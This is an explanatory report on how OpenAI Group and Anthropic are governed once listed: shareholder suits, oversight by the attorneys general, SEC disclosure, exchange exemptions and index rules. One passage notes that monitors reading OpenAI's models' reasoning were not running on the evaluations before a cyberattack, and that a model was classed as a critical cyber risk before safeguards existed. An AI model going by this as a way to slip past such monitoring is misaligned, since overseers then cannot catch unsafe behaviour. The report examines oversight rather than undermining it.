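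The statute's phrase "financial or other benefit" may allow a more ambitious claim. If OpenAI Group spent $5 billion on free access to its models for poor countries, a shareholder could argue that the Foundation had received a special benefit, because the spending advanced its charitable purpose at all shareholders' expense. The Foundation would reply that OpenAI Group's charter states the same purpose, so the company was pursuing its own aim. The Foundation's argument seems stronger, since otherwise almost any spending on the mission would count as a deal with the controller.

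The definition leaves out some powerful investors. Microsoft held about 27% of the equity in October 2025, but it probably has less than the required third of the votes, and it appoints no directors. A Faegre Drinker (2022) guide, updated in June 2026, still sets out the older case law, under which a smaller holder could count as a controller if it in fact controlled the company's business. Some law professors argue that this case law still governs holders outside the statute, a claim that *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls "jaw-dropping".

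### Suits over misleading statements

Federal securities law lets investors sue if the company misled them about a decision, but not because they think the decision was too cautious. They don't need to own a minimum number of shares, and thousands of small investors can sue together in a class action. A company cannot defend a false statement by saying it served the mission.

The claims that matter most after a listing arise under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 and Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 11 lets investors sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Rule 10b-5 also covers later statements, but investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss.

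In the example of the delayed model, suppose the board postpones the release and, three weeks later, the company tells investors that it is on schedule. People who buy shares after that statement and lose money when the truth comes out could have a good claim under Rule 10b-5. The claim would be much weaker if the company had said nothing about the schedule. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that silence violates the part of the rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

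A Section 11 claim is easier to prove, but it limits what investors can recover. An investor who paid $111.50 for an Anthropic share on its first day and sued when it was worth $58.10 would have lost $53.40. Even if the registration statement had been misleading, that investor could recover at most $24.90, because the law measures the loss from no more than the $83 offer price. Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering, which can be very difficult once early investors are selling other shares on the same exchange.

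These suits give a mission-driven company a strong reason to describe its priorities frankly, because an investor will find it harder to claim surprise when directors sacrifice profit if the prospectus clearly warned that they might.

### Which court, and could it be arbitration?

Companies often use their charter or bylaws to choose where shareholders can sue. A Delaware company can require suits over directors' duties to be filed in Delaware's courts, where a specialist judge decides them without a jury. In 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court also allowed companies to require Securities Act claims to be filed in federal court, although the act also lets investors sue in state court. Such clauses stop investors from choosing a court more favorable to them and spare the company parallel suits over the same events.

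Mandatory arbitration would restrict shareholders much more. An arbitrator would decide each claim, usually in private and with very limited rights of appeal. If the clause also banned class actions, few people would spend tens of thousands of dollars to recover a loss of $500.

The SEC's staff had long discouraged companies from going public with clauses that require investors to arbitrate federal securities claims. In September 2025 the SEC announced that such a clause would not affect whether it lets a registration statement take effect. It did not endorse these clauses, and said it would focus on whether companies disclosed them properly.

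Delaware law probably prevents OpenAI Group and Anthropic from using a clause that keeps shareholder suits out of the state's courts. Delaware already barred companies from closing its courts to suits over directors' duties. An amendment that took effect in August 2025 covers other claims that people bring as shareholders, and requires any clause on where to sue to leave at least one Delaware court available. A company could move to a state with looser rules, but its board would have to propose the move and holders of a majority of the voting shares would have to approve it.

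### Are the directors answerable to anyone?

Fried and Reiter argue that people like the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees are "agents without principals". Investors cannot replace them, and the duty to balance interests gives courts little to enforce. The public they are supposed to serve cannot sue under the PBC statute. No pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity, because that is harder to measure than profit. Critics usually worry that such guardians will give in to investors, and Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission.

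The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that a largely self-selecting board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board by giving the licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely.

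They see the same pattern in the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. When an executive told OpenAI's directors that they could not let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Altman returned, and several researchers known for their safety concerns later left.

Two examples are not much evidence, and both can be interpreted differently. Unilever's shares also suffered from its failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in early 2022. At OpenAI, investors ended up with shares worth far more than before the crisis. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

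The usual reply is that the Foundation is answerable, but not to shareholders. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. This is a reasonable answer for the public but offers investors little, because the attorneys general's role is to protect the mission. Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor, although a large enough majority of shareholders could end its powers under the terms Fried and Reiter described in May 2026.

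Investors may get more protection from practical pressures. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's directors will harm investors in the near future. Competitors could quickly release whatever OpenAI held back, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation would also have less to give away if the company earned less. Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over the long run, as new directors arrive and circumstances change unpredictably.

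Shareholders other than the Foundation may have a slightly stronger right to remove some of OpenAI Group's directors than it first appears. Fried and Reiter read the charter as requiring two-thirds of the shares the Foundation does not own, instead of two-thirds of all shares. On their reading, removing a director would take 67% of the other investors' votes, compared with about 85% if the Foundation's present stake counted too. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

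## Who can hold the foundation itself to its purpose?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take the Foundation to court if it neglects its charitable purpose, and almost nobody else can. Public shareholders would own part of OpenAI Group but would have no rights in the charity that controls it. The people the charity is meant to benefit normally cannot sue it either.

### Why enforcement falls to the state

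An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees waste their money. A charity serves a purpose, and the people who might benefit are usually too numerous and loosely defined for courts to let each of them sue. Courts instead leave enforcement mainly to the state attorney general, who represents the public. OpenAI is an extreme case, because the Delaware Department of Justice identifies the Foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". If any of them could sue, some would demand that OpenAI slow down and others that it speed up.

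The exceptions vary by state. A charity's own directors can often sue their colleagues, and a donor can sometimes enforce a condition attached to a gift. In California, the attorney general can also authorise an outsider to sue. Owning shares in a company that the charity controls is not an exception. Shareholders can protect their investment by suing the Foundation for using its control to take value from OpenAI Group, but that kind of suit does not protect the mission.

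The Foundation has two supervisors because it is incorporated in Delaware and works in California. California's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

Everyone else has to persuade one of these two officials to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Bonta could weigh the two letters as he liked, because outsiders generally cannot force an attorney general to sue.

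### The conditions of October 2025

The attorneys general negotiated conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization, rather than going to court to try to stop it. As a result, they can enforce specific promises as well as the general duties of a charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent just over a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

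Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions, many of which appear in both states' documents. Besides the Foundation's control of the board and its vetoes, the main ones are:

1. OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation, and the recapitalization leaves the Foundation's own mission unchanged.
2. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors are independent, as judged by the company's board.
3. OpenAI Group publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware's PBC statute requires a report only every two years, and only to shareholders.
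4. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
5. The Foundation has access to the company's research, models and employees.

OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter. Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

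Neither state has to approve a listing. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires notice of a listing only if it involves another step that requires notice.

| Step | Does the Foundation have to consent? | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| A listing that leaves the Class N shares' rights alone | No | None |
| A charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares | Yes | 21 days |
| A change of control of OpenAI Group | Yes, if it is a sale of the company | 21 days |
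| A change to OpenAI Group's mission | Yes | 21 days |
| A material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority | The Foundation makes the change itself | In advance, with no fixed period |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not among its listed vetoes | 21 days |

Delaware gets the same 21 days' notice, except for a move out of California. During that time, an attorney general who dislikes the plan can negotiate or prepare a lawsuit. After 21 days, the notice rule no longer stops the Foundation from consenting.

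The rules are less clear if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock. The memorandum does not list this as a separate reason for notice, and it does not define "change of control." Transferring the stock to someone else would almost certainly be a change of control, and giving it up altogether probably would be too, since other shareholders would then choose the directors.

The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. It could therefore outlast the control it is supposed to protect, because the Foundation keeps that control only while it holds its Class N stock.

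### What each state could do about a breach

The California memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general could ask for an order making the Foundation keep a particular promise. He could also use his ordinary powers over charities, under which courts can block a transaction, remove directors or make them repay money the charity has lost.

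California's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI supplying accurate and complete information. If OpenAI hid something important, the attorney general could try to reopen the recapitalization itself. A court would probably be reluctant to reverse it, because investors have since put in more than $100 billion and public shareholders may soon own shares too.

California's agreement is with the Foundation, although many of the promises in it concern what OpenAI Group will do. If the company failed to publish its annual report, California's simplest claim would be against the Foundation for not making it publish one. The deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the Foundation, which shows how little separates the two organisations in practice.

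Jennings set out Delaware's conditions in a Statement of No Objection. Her most likely remedy is to sue in the Court of Chancery on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries. Two days after the recapitalization, the Financial Times quoted her as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

Charity law gives both states power over OpenAI Group mainly through the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that the states could act if the Safety and Security Committee let OpenAI Group release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They could not use charity law to challenge an ordinary business decision that the Foundation had no duty to prevent.

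### Supervising themselves

This system depends on the Foundation's directors being willing to overrule OpenAI Group, and nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed on 9 September 2026. Christiano's appointment met, about six weeks before the deadline, California's requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. OpenAI Report Card, a page by campaigners critical of the restructuring, calls this "the bare minimum".

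Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was blunter at the time of the recapitalization. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He overlooked Sam Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, and Kolter has since testified about two requests to delay models. But the overlap makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Foundation agrees with the company's decisions or has not examined them separately.

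OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, and its safeguards include annual training and an independent majority on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano cannot outvote the other nine, but they can demand explanations and tell the attorneys general if they think their colleagues are neglecting the mission. That may be the most useful safeguard, because the attorneys general otherwise rely heavily on what OpenAI chooses to tell them.

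The test of independence is weaker because the company's board applies it to its own members. According to OpenAI Report Card, Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. D'Angelo was on the Safety and Security Committee in November 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties don't prove that any director put private interests first, but an outside body would probably examine them more closely than a board judging its own members.

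Completely separate boards would not remove every conflict either. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only after a very large rise in the share price, gives even the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

Taylor's testimony in May 2026 added to the doubts. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop a release, but the question was about research, so his answer does not show that the Foundation has given up its oversight.

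### The September 2026 review

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 commitments. It found no clear breach but could confirm full compliance with only five.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Same mission, control through Class N stock |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice of changes, meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
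| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, resources for the Foundation, independent directors |
| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 | Committees of independent directors, the second Foundation-only director, the annual report |

The eight presumed ratings mostly mean that nothing public suggested a breach. The attorneys general may know more, but neither they nor OpenAI has published anything about their meetings.

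The most serious doubt is whether OpenAI Group's directors considered only the mission when making safety decisions before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, was 17 months old, although OpenAI had said it would review the policy at least once a year. The policy did not mention the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk before it had added safeguards for that level to the policy.

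These are signs of poor preparation, but they do not show that directors put shareholders first, because a board can make a careless decision without thinking about the share price. To prove a breach of this condition, an attorney general would need minutes, emails or testimony showing what the directors considered. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack, which could produce that kind of evidence.

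OpenAI Report Card also accuses OpenAI of dropping "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Such a change matters less for enforcement than it may seem, because the memorandum ties the mission to the wording of the Foundation's certificate. Delaware's summary of that mission still includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

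Christiano's appointment settled one of the review's open points, but the question of the annual report remains open. Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after the recapitalization's late-October anniversary, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without giving a date for the first, so OpenAI might argue that the report is not yet late.

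The review called for OpenAI to use the report to explain how the Safety and Security Committee learned about safety incidents, whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so a much less informative document might satisfy it. If OpenAI published nothing, the breach would be easy to prove, because a court would not need to judge anyone's motives.

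### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, as a donor, tried to hold OpenAI to its purpose. He argued that he gave it about $38 million in its early years for a charitable purpose. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no conditions, that a nonprofit still controlled the business, and that Musk had once pushed for a for-profit company.

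Musk wanted OpenAI to pay its own nonprofit more than $130 billion, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles and undo the restructuring. The $130 billion was about 15% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. A donor's lawsuit could therefore have cost investors a great deal, even though they had done nothing wrong.

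On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists the cut-off dates as August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for a third claim. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

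The verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves improperly. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company OpenAI had formed, but the jury never had to decide whether it agreed with them.

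Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A separate appeal to the same court by his company xAI concerns trade secrets, not OpenAI's charitable purpose.

The verdict does not stop either state from suing. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, far longer than Musk had. But California agreed not to object to the recapitalization, so it is more likely to sue over a broken promise or a later decision than over the restructuring.

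### When an attorney general's demand lowers the share price

Suppose OpenAI Group has listed and is about to release a model that investors expect to be very profitable. California's attorney general concludes that the model could help criminals shut down hospital computer networks. He demands that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release, and the shares fall by 20%. At the latest valuation, the Foundation loses about $55 billion and the other shareholders about $195 billion.

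The Foundation could object that its directors had studied the risk in good faith and reached a different conclusion. Courts generally leave honest judgements to a charity's directors, so the attorney general would have to show that they had ignored the evidence or put money before the mission. The Foundation could also argue that attorneys general usually try to protect a charity's assets, while this one had just wiped out more than twice the amount the Foundation had committed to give. But the Foundation's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its money is only a means to that end.

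OpenAI Group could object that it is not a charity and is not subject to orders from a charity regulator. California's AI safety law applies to the company directly, but the attorney general would need to show a breach of that law to rely on it. The company's objection would be of little use if the Foundation's committee agreed to stop the release.

Public shareholders would be in the weakest position. They could ask to be heard in court, but their complaint would be about lost money, which OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider on safety issues. If the committee stopped the release, shareholders could sue the Foundation as the controlling holder, but they would have to show how it had benefited at their expense from a decision that cost it $55 billion. Their best claim would be that the company had misled them about the model's risks or the state's power to intervene. They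 might also be able to sell their shares, but only after the price had fallen, as happened at Hershey when Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed a sale of the company in 2002.

Shareholders would have a better case if the demand had nothing to do with safety. Suppose the attorney general wanted OpenAI Group to give California's schools free access to its best model. The company's directors would have to weigh the cost to shareholders, and they could refuse. The Foundation could replace them, but shareholders with enough shares could sue the new board for failing to balance their interests against the mission. They would probably lose, because free access for schools is easy to defend as part of the mission.

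Delaware's attorney general might also object, because she represents humanity as a whole and the money spent on California's schools might do more good in a poorer country. The California memorandum has no rule for settling a disagreement between the two states, so the Foundation might have to defend the same decision to two attorneys general who disagree about it.

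## What must such a company disclose, and which exchange rules can it skip?

A company with an unusual control structure can sell shares to the American public if it describes that structure fully and accurately. No federal regulator decides whether the terms are fair. The two main exchanges let a company skip several rules on independent directors if one holder has most of the votes to elect its board, as the Foundation does at OpenAI Group.

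### What the SEC checks

When a company files an S-1, the SEC's staff review it and send written comments. They can ask the company to explain more clearly who controls it or to add a risk that the draft omits, but they can't make it change its structure. The company amends the filing until the staff have no more questions. If OpenAI Group described the powers of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee vaguely, the staff could ask when the committee may stop a release, but they could not demand that shareholders get a say.

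The prospectus, the part of the S-1 that investors receive, must state that the SEC has not approved or disapproved the shares. Some states used to judge whether an offering was fair to investors, but since 1996 federal law has barred them from doing this for shares listed on a major exchange.

OpenAI Group can keep its S-1 and earlier drafts confidential at first, but it must publish them all at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which a company presents itself to large investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Readers could then compare the drafts to see how the description of the Foundation's powers had changed. The SEC also publishes its comments and the company's replies, but usually only after trading has begun.

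### The questions for OpenAI Group

Most of the rules on what a company must disclose in its S-1 and later reports are in the SEC's Regulation S-K. The table shows how the rules about control apply to OpenAI Group.

| Subject | What the company must disclose | Questions for OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| Share classes | The votes, dividends and liquidation rights of the shares on sale, and any other class that limits them | Which class would the public buy? Does it vote on mergers and on removing directors? |
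| Large holders | Anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the holdings of directors and top executives | What percentage do the Foundation and Microsoft own now? Who holds Class B? |
| Changes of control | Known arrangements that could later transfer control | Could the Foundation sell, pledge or give up its Class N stock? |
| Directors | Five years of work history, other company boards, and any arrangement under which someone chose them | How many also sit on the Foundation's board? |
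| Related parties | Deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large holder has a material interest | What does the Foundation receive free of charge? What does the company buy from directors' businesses? |
| Contracts | Copies of the charter, the bylaws and important contracts | What does the committee's approval right cover? |
| Risks | The main reasons the investment could lose money | When might the mission reduce returns? How does the board define "safety and security issues"? |

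The contracts could be the most informative part of the disclosure. A company has to attach important contracts that fall outside its ordinary business, and most contracts with its directors or large shareholders. The unpublished contract that gives the Foundation's committee its approval right probably fits both descriptions. OpenAI Group could black out confidential passages only if they were immaterial to investors, and it would be hard to claim that a clause determining which releases the committee can stop is immaterial.

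The related-party rule exempts an interest in a deal that comes only from owning shares in the other company, if the listed company's insiders together own less than 10% of that company. OpenAI Group might therefore not have to list its $20 billion contract with Cerebras as a related-party deal, although Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo reportedly own stakes in the chipmaker. Another rule partly fills this gap by requiring a company to describe, for each director it calls independent, the kinds of relationships its board considered in making that decision. D'Angelo's stake would probably appear there if the board considers him independent, but Altman's and Brockman's would not, because they are executives. Bret Taylor's case is different because he runs Sierra as well as owning shares in it.

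Anthropic's prospectus suggests which risk warnings to expect. The company told investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and that the interests of its trust and co-founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. OpenAI Group would also have to disclose some risks that Anthropic does not face: its directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety issues, two attorneys general can put pressure on its controlling holder, and that holder may need to sell billions of dollars of shares to pay for its grants.

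### Reporting after the listing

A listed company must publish annual and quarterly reports. Within four business days, it must also report certain events, including a change of control, a charter amendment, and the arrival or departure of a director. If the Foundation owned more than 10% of the listed class, it would have to report its own sales within two business days, so public shareholders would soon learn of the sales, though not necessarily the reasons for them.

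Public shareholders might wait longer to hear that the Foundation's committee had stopped a release, because that is not one of the listed events. The exchanges expect companies to publish news promptly if it is likely to move the share price, but investors generally cannot sue when a company breaks an exchange's rule. OpenAI Group might therefore say nothing until its next quarterly report, as long as its silence did not make an earlier statement misleading.

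Companies must also publish the results of shareholder votes, but only as totals. Suppose early investors hold 220 Class B shares and the public holds 780 Class A shares, with one vote each. If all the Class B shares and 340 of the Class A shares support a proposal, it passes with 56% of the vote even though most of the public's votes were against it. *Patching Proxy Plumbing* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds, endowments and other large investors, asked the SEC in October 2025 to require separate results for each class. The CII was also disappointed that the SEC had dropped a project on the voting process from its agenda.

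The SEC seems more inclined to cut disclosure requirements than to add them. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on a broad review of Regulation S-K, and he has supported letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. By the time OpenAI Group files its S-1, the rules may require less disclosure than they do now.

### What a controlled company can skip

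Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and to have independent directors decide on board nominations and executive pay. A "controlled company" is exempt from these requirements. The exchange's manual, NYSE (2026), defines it as a company in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. Nasdaq uses the same test, and Nasdaq (2009) clarified that only votes in director elections count.

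A group of shareholders can qualify as the controlling shareholder if its members have agreed how to vote their shares on directors, as Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018) explains. A company chooses controlled status when it applies to list and must disclose any exemption it relies on.

Several rules still apply to a controlled company:

1. It needs an audit committee of at least three directors, all of them independent.
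2. Its independent directors must meet regularly without management.
3. Shareholders must approve most new plans that pay employees in shares.
4. Shareholders must approve some very large issues of new shares, such as an acquisition paid for with shares equal to 20% or more of those already outstanding.
5. It needs a code of conduct and a policy for recovering executives' bonuses that it paid because of an accounting error.

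The votes on share plans and large share issues would be valuable to OpenAI Group's public shareholders, if their shares carry votes. The rule on acquisitions also partly limits the company's power to issue Class B stock to buy another business without the Foundation's consent. But 20% of OpenAI Group is worth about $250 billion at its latest valuation, and very few purchases would be that large.

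The audit committee oversees the company's accounts and its outside auditor. Its members cannot accept consulting fees from the company, and normally cannot be affiliated with it or with a body that controls it. Under the NYSE's rules, a new company needs one independent member on the committee when it lists, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

The important exception for OpenAI Group lets a director of both a listed company and its controlling body join the listed company's audit committee, provided they receive only ordinary directors' pay and are otherwise independent. At many companies, the audit committee reviews deals with related parties. Because the two boards overlap so much, the people reviewing OpenAI Group's deals with the Foundation could all be Foundation directors.

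### Would OpenAI Group use the exemption?

OpenAI has already promised California most of what the exemption would let it skip. If it used the exemption, only the attorney general could enforce those promises. Public shareholders would be better off if it declined, because the exchange could then also act and, in an extreme case, delist the shares.

The exchanges also have stricter tests of independence than the California agreement, which leaves the decision to the company's board. The exchanges let the board decide too, but only after ruling out certain relationships. Their rules differ, so the choice of exchange could matter. Under the NYSE's rules, a director is not independent if payments between the listed company and a business that employs the director exceed 2% of that business's revenue or $1 million, whichever is higher. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000,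 whichever is higher.

Suppose Sierra has revenue of $200 million and pays OpenAI Group $10 million a year for its models. On the NYSE, the limit would be 2% of Sierra's revenue, or $4 million, so Taylor would not count as independent. On Nasdaq, the limit would be 5% of OpenAI Group's revenue, or about $2.5 billion, so Taylor would pass. Sierra's actual payments are not public, but the S-1 might have to disclose them.

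### A controller with little or no equity

The controlled-company test depends only on votes. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so the company would almost certainly qualify whether the Foundation owned 26% of the equity, 22% or none.

Anthropic's case is less clear because its trust elects four of seven directors and has no vote on the other three, and the exchanges' definition does not explain how to add up votes for different seats. Anthropic counts as controlled because the trust can elect a majority of the board, although the trust's share has no economic rights. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

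The usual reason for the exemption is that a majority owner has its own money at stake and should be free to choose who runs its company. This reason is weaker when the controller owns a minority of the equity, and does not apply when it owns none. In both cases, public shareholders bear most or all of the financial losses from a bad appointment, but have fewer independent directors to protect them.

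Trustees with no financial stake may well choose independent directors anyway, but the exemption also lets executives join the committees that choose directors and set pay. At a company controlled by a nonprofit, that could weaken both the nonprofit and the public shareholders, because managers would gain influence over the board that is supposed to supervise them.

If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock and nobody else held a majority of the votes, OpenAI Group would lose its controlled status. Under the NYSE's rules, its nominating and pay committees would each need an independent member immediately and an independent majority within 90 days. The company would have a year to make both committees fully independent and give the board an independent majority.

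### Why unequal votes must come before the listing

Both exchanges let a company list with unequal classes of shares, but once listed, it cannot reduce existing public shareholders' votes in a way that treats them worse than other shareholders. For example, it cannot create a new class with ten votes per share for its founder, cap the votes of any one shareholder, or give extra votes to people who have held their shares for several years.

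From the 1920s the NYSE generally refused to list companies with non-voting common stock, a policy known as "one share, one vote". In the 1980s many companies wanted unequal votes as a defence against takeovers, and rival markets were willing to list them. NYSE (1986) proposed loosening the policy to avoid losing these companies. The SEC responded in 1988 with a rule that barred listed companies from taking votes away from existing shareholders, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because the SEC had no authority over how companies allocate votes. The exchanges later adopted similar rules themselves.

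The timing matters because a buyer in an IPO can read the terms and refuse to buy, while an existing shareholder can only sell, probably after the price has fallen. Small shareholders also find it hard to resist together. If a company offers a slightly higher dividend in exchange for giving up votes, each may accept because one person's votes make no difference, even if all would be better off refusing.

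These rules would stop OpenAI Group from reducing public shareholders' voting power by giving the Foundation extra votes after a listing. They would probably not stop it from issuing more Class B shares, since companies can usually keep issuing shares of a class that existed when they listed. They also don't help holders of shares that never had votes.

They might protect the shareholders' right to remove a director by a two-thirds vote. If OpenAI Group abolished that right after listing, public shareholders would lose that vote while the Foundation kept its own power to dismiss directors. If the company wants to abolish the right, it therefore has a reason to do so before listing.

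### Index funds have to buy

An index fund buys the shares in a published list, such as the S&P 500, whatever each company's voting structure. About $7.5 trillion directly tracks the S&P 500 alone, according to Bloomberg Intelligence data that Quartz (2026) cites. The companies that write index rules therefore help decide whether millions of savers own shares in OpenAI Group.

In 2026 the three main American index providers reconsidered their rules because SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list. To join the S&P 500, a company normally needs 12 months of public trading, a profit over its last four quarters combined, and at least 10% of its shares available for the public to trade. Fortune (2026) reported that S&P was considering a shorter wait of six months for companies worth more than about $112 billion, and no profit or minimum-float test for them. (A company's float is the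 part of its shares that the public can trade.)

Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that if S&P made these changes, regulators should reconsider whether index providers are investment advisers, which owe legal duties to their clients. On 4 June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced that, after its consultation, it would leave all three criteria for the S&P 500 unchanged, as Markets Media reported. OpenAI Group is losing money, so it could not join the index until it makes a profit. Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated that joining would lead index funds to buy more than $8 billion of the company's shares, according to Wealth Professional's *S&P holds firm on profitability and locks SpaceX out of the 500*.

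Nasdaq and FTSE Russell made entry faster:

| Index | Earliest entry before | Earliest entry since May 2026 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months | 12 months | A profit over the last four quarters |
| Nasdaq-100 | 3 months | 15 trading days | A market value that ranks among the index's top 40 |
| Russell US indexes | The next quarterly review | After 5 trading days | A tradable value above the cut-off for the largest 500 companies |

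Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026) measures a new company's full value at the end of its seventh trading day, and OpenAI Group would easily rank in the top 40. Only companies listed on Nasdaq can join the Nasdaq-100, so fast entry is also a reason to list there. Nasdaq (2026) applies a cap of three times the float to companies that list few of their shares, so index funds must buy less.

FTSE Russell's change matters more for voting rights. Its indexes previously required public shareholders to hold at least 5% of a company's votes. That rule followed a consultation in 2017, the year Snap sold non-voting shares to the public. S&P went further that year and barred new companies with unequal share classes from the S&P 500, but it dropped the ban in 2023. In February 2026, FTSE Russell expected some upcoming listings to fall short of its minimums, according to a Reuters report in The Financial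 Express (2026). Since May, new companies below the minimum for float or voting rights can still enter its indexes under certain conditions, according to FTSE Russell (2026).

OpenAI Group could have been a difficult case under the old rule because its public shareholders might have well over 5% of the votes on mergers but none in director elections. Under the new rule, such a structure is less likely to keep a company out.

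### Should unequal votes expire?

CII has long opposed unequal votes. *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* (2025) states CII's policy that "Each share of common stock should have one vote". CII argues that insiders whose votes far exceed their stake are not properly accountable to the people who bear most of the losses. In 2025 it extended the policy to contracts that have the same effect as special shares, and said boards should not sign away decisions central to their job. The contract that lets the Foundation's committee stop OpenAI Group's releases looks like the kind CII had in mind.

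CII also proposed a compromise in 2018, asking both exchanges to require unequal votes to expire within seven years of a listing unless shareholders voted to keep them. A founder's judgement may be worth protecting at first, but the founder can lose touch with the business or leave the votes to heirs who never understood it. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, found in 2018 that several years after listing, companies with permanent unequal votes were worth less than those whose unequal votes had an expiry date. This doesn't prove that permanent control caused the difference, since founders who accept a time limit may already run better companies.

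The main argument for letting companies choose their own terms is that nobody has to accept them, and informed buyers can pay less for shares with weak rights. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* expected that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Strict rules could also lead companies to stay private, in which case most people couldn't buy their shares at all.

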